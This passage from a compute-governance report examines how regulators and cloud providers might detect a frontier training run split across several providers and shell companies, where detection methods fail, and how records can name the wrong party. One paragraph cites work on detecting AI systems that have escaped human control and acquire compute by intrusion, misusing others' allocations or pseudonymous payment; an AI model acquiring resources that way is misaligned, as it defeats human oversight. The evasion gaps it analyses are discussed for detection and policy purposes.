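Matching records are also stronger evidence when they come from separate companies. If the host's rack plan, the lessor's inventory and the manufacturer's sales records all show the same serial number, somebody would have had to alter three companies' files to fake it. Five documents from the shell company are weaker evidence, because one person could have written them all.

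### Runs divided among several providers

A sponsor may also spread a run across clusters rented from several companies. Dividing a run is not suspicious in itself. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained across more than one data centre. The concern is "compute structuring", dividing or disguising work to avoid regulation, much as money launderers split a large deposit into small ones that banks don't have to report.

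Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud companies could detect compute structuring if they kept the right records and shared some of them. For each job, a provider would have to record the hardware, the duration, the speed of the connections between machines, and how much data entered and left. It would also have to verify its customers' identities to tell which jobs belonged to the same customer. It would then have to report large jobs to the other providers or to a regulator.

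Their method first checks each job against thresholds for total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as potential training. The method then adds up each customer's suspected training jobs, combining jobs that ran one after another as well as simultaneous jobs that exchanged enough data. If the total or the combined speed is too high, somebody inspects the customer.

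Suppose a law applies to runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a sponsor divides a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ equally among four neoclouds. Each neocloud has a job of 3 × 10²⁵, about the size of the run in the invented hall, and has no reason to report it under that law. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ for the first step, so all four jobs would enter the calculation. If the neoclouds shared their figures, the total would show that the run exceeds the law's threshold.

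However, the calculation totals each customer's compute separately. If four apparently unrelated shell companies signed the four contracts, it would produce four totals of 3 × 10²⁵, none of which would raise an alarm. Seferis and Fist propose sharing customer identifiers instead of legal names to protect privacy. To catch this sponsor, the four neoclouds would have to give all four shell companies the same identifier, so they would first have to discover who was behind the companies. Ansari considers identity checks straightforward for one provider and coordination between providers harder.

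Seferis and Fist also write that cloud companies are already required to verify their customers' identities. That overstates the position in the US, where the government proposed such checks in 2024 but never adopted them. The sponsor's bank may be better placed than any neocloud to spot the connection, because it could see transfers to four new companies in the same month.

#### Can each provider recognise its own part?

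Rahman and Tajdari point out that the argument depends on each provider correctly classifying the work on its own GPUs. Seferis and Fist answer part of this objection. They write that a customer can add activity to disguise a job but can't reduce the computing power and bandwidth that training needs.

But Seferis and Fist's thresholds would flag a lot of ordinary work. The first step counts the operations the hardware could perform in theory, so 300 GB200s running at full 16-bit speed would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days, whether they were training a model or running a chatbot. Seferis and Fist accept some unnecessary inspections because they think only a few companies can afford frontier training. A neocloud with dozens of large inference customers would still need a finer classifier, such as Rahman and Tajdari's, to decide whom to inspect.

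The number of providers is also a problem. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers could run frontier training. CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe, Fluidstack, Nscale and Lambda already rent out GPUs, as do Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. If a run were divided among providers, each would need to supply only part of the cluster. One provider that refused to share its records could leave the total below the threshold.

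#### Traffic between the parts

Parts of a run that train at the same time normally have to exchange updates, so each neocloud's flow records may contain an address that leads to the others. Seferis and Fist cite training methods that reduce this traffic about 500-fold. They argue that a frontier model's remaining traffic would still stand out, because an ordinary training run exchanges little data with the outside world. They concede that their detection method fails if the parts can train almost independently.

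Newer work suggests this failure is becoming more likely. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) calculates that small sites could join a large run using internet connections slower than the average American household's. Nobody has shown this at the frontier, and the largest published run of the type Rahman models used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about one two-hundredth of 10²⁶. Rahman also notes that a regulator who found one site might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger run. The regulator would then have evidence of training but, as with the alarm in Hall A, would not know which run it came from.

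Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies compare what they know through a system like the one US financial institutions use to share signs of fraud, in which each contributes a few key indicators. For divided runs, the indicators could include rental dates, numbers of GPUs, outside addresses and the account that paid.

Other evidence depends less on sharing. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and records of who has held the chips could still work when a developer spreads training over small clusters. Rahman adds that every extra site needs people to install and maintain its hardware, any of whom might report it. Rahman's point applies mainly to developers that own their hardware. A sponsor that rents from four neoclouds doesn't need its own installers, but it leaves four sets of contracts, invoices and support messages.

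### How the records could name the wrong party

Records can all agree and still identify someone who had nothing to do with the run. If an intruder uses a stolen account, the audit log, job records and invoice will all identify the account's owner. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which considers how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, distinguishes between breaking into other people's machines, misusing computing power already allocated to someone, and paying with pseudonymous money. It notes that each leaves a different financial trail. The distinction is also useful when the culprit is a person rather than an AI system.

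A stolen account is an unlikely explanation for the invented run. At $3 per GPU-hour, 3,500 GPUs cost about $15 million over 60 days, and the victim would probably notice the bill. Misuse within a large organisation is more plausible. If a company already rents 50,000 GPUs, a few employees could use some of them for an outside sponsor without changing the invoice. The records would correctly list the company as the customer, but its managers might know nothing about the run. To find out who was responsible, an investigator would need the company's internal approvals and its user directory, which shows whose account started the job.

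Names can also be deliberately misleading, since anyone can name a job or a folder after a rival laboratory. In the smuggling network that included Hao Global, participants allegedly relabelled Nvidia chips with a nonexistent brand and described them on export papers as generic computer parts, according to Arnold & Porter (2025). An investigator should give little weight to a name the account holder typed, and more to a fact an outsider recorded, such as which customer an internet provider had assigned an address to. Even that record identifies a connection rather than the person using it, so a contractor who used the laboratory's network during a visit would appear under the laboratory's address.

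An innocent reseller is probably the easiest party to accuse by mistake, because its name is on the contract, the invoice and the bank transfer. Unlike a shell company, it has staff, other customers and a history of similar sales. It also charges a markup, so the payments it receives and makes don't match. A reseller that adds 10% would receive about $16.6 million from its customer and pay the neocloud $15.1 million, so a search for two equal payments, like those in the Hao Global case, would miss the connection.

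The reseller's sales ledger should list the next party in the chain, and an honest reseller has good reason to hand it over. But the investigator can't be sure in advance that the reseller is honest, and a dishonest one might warn the sponsor, so it is safer to secure the neocloud's logs and the bank's records before asking for the ledger.
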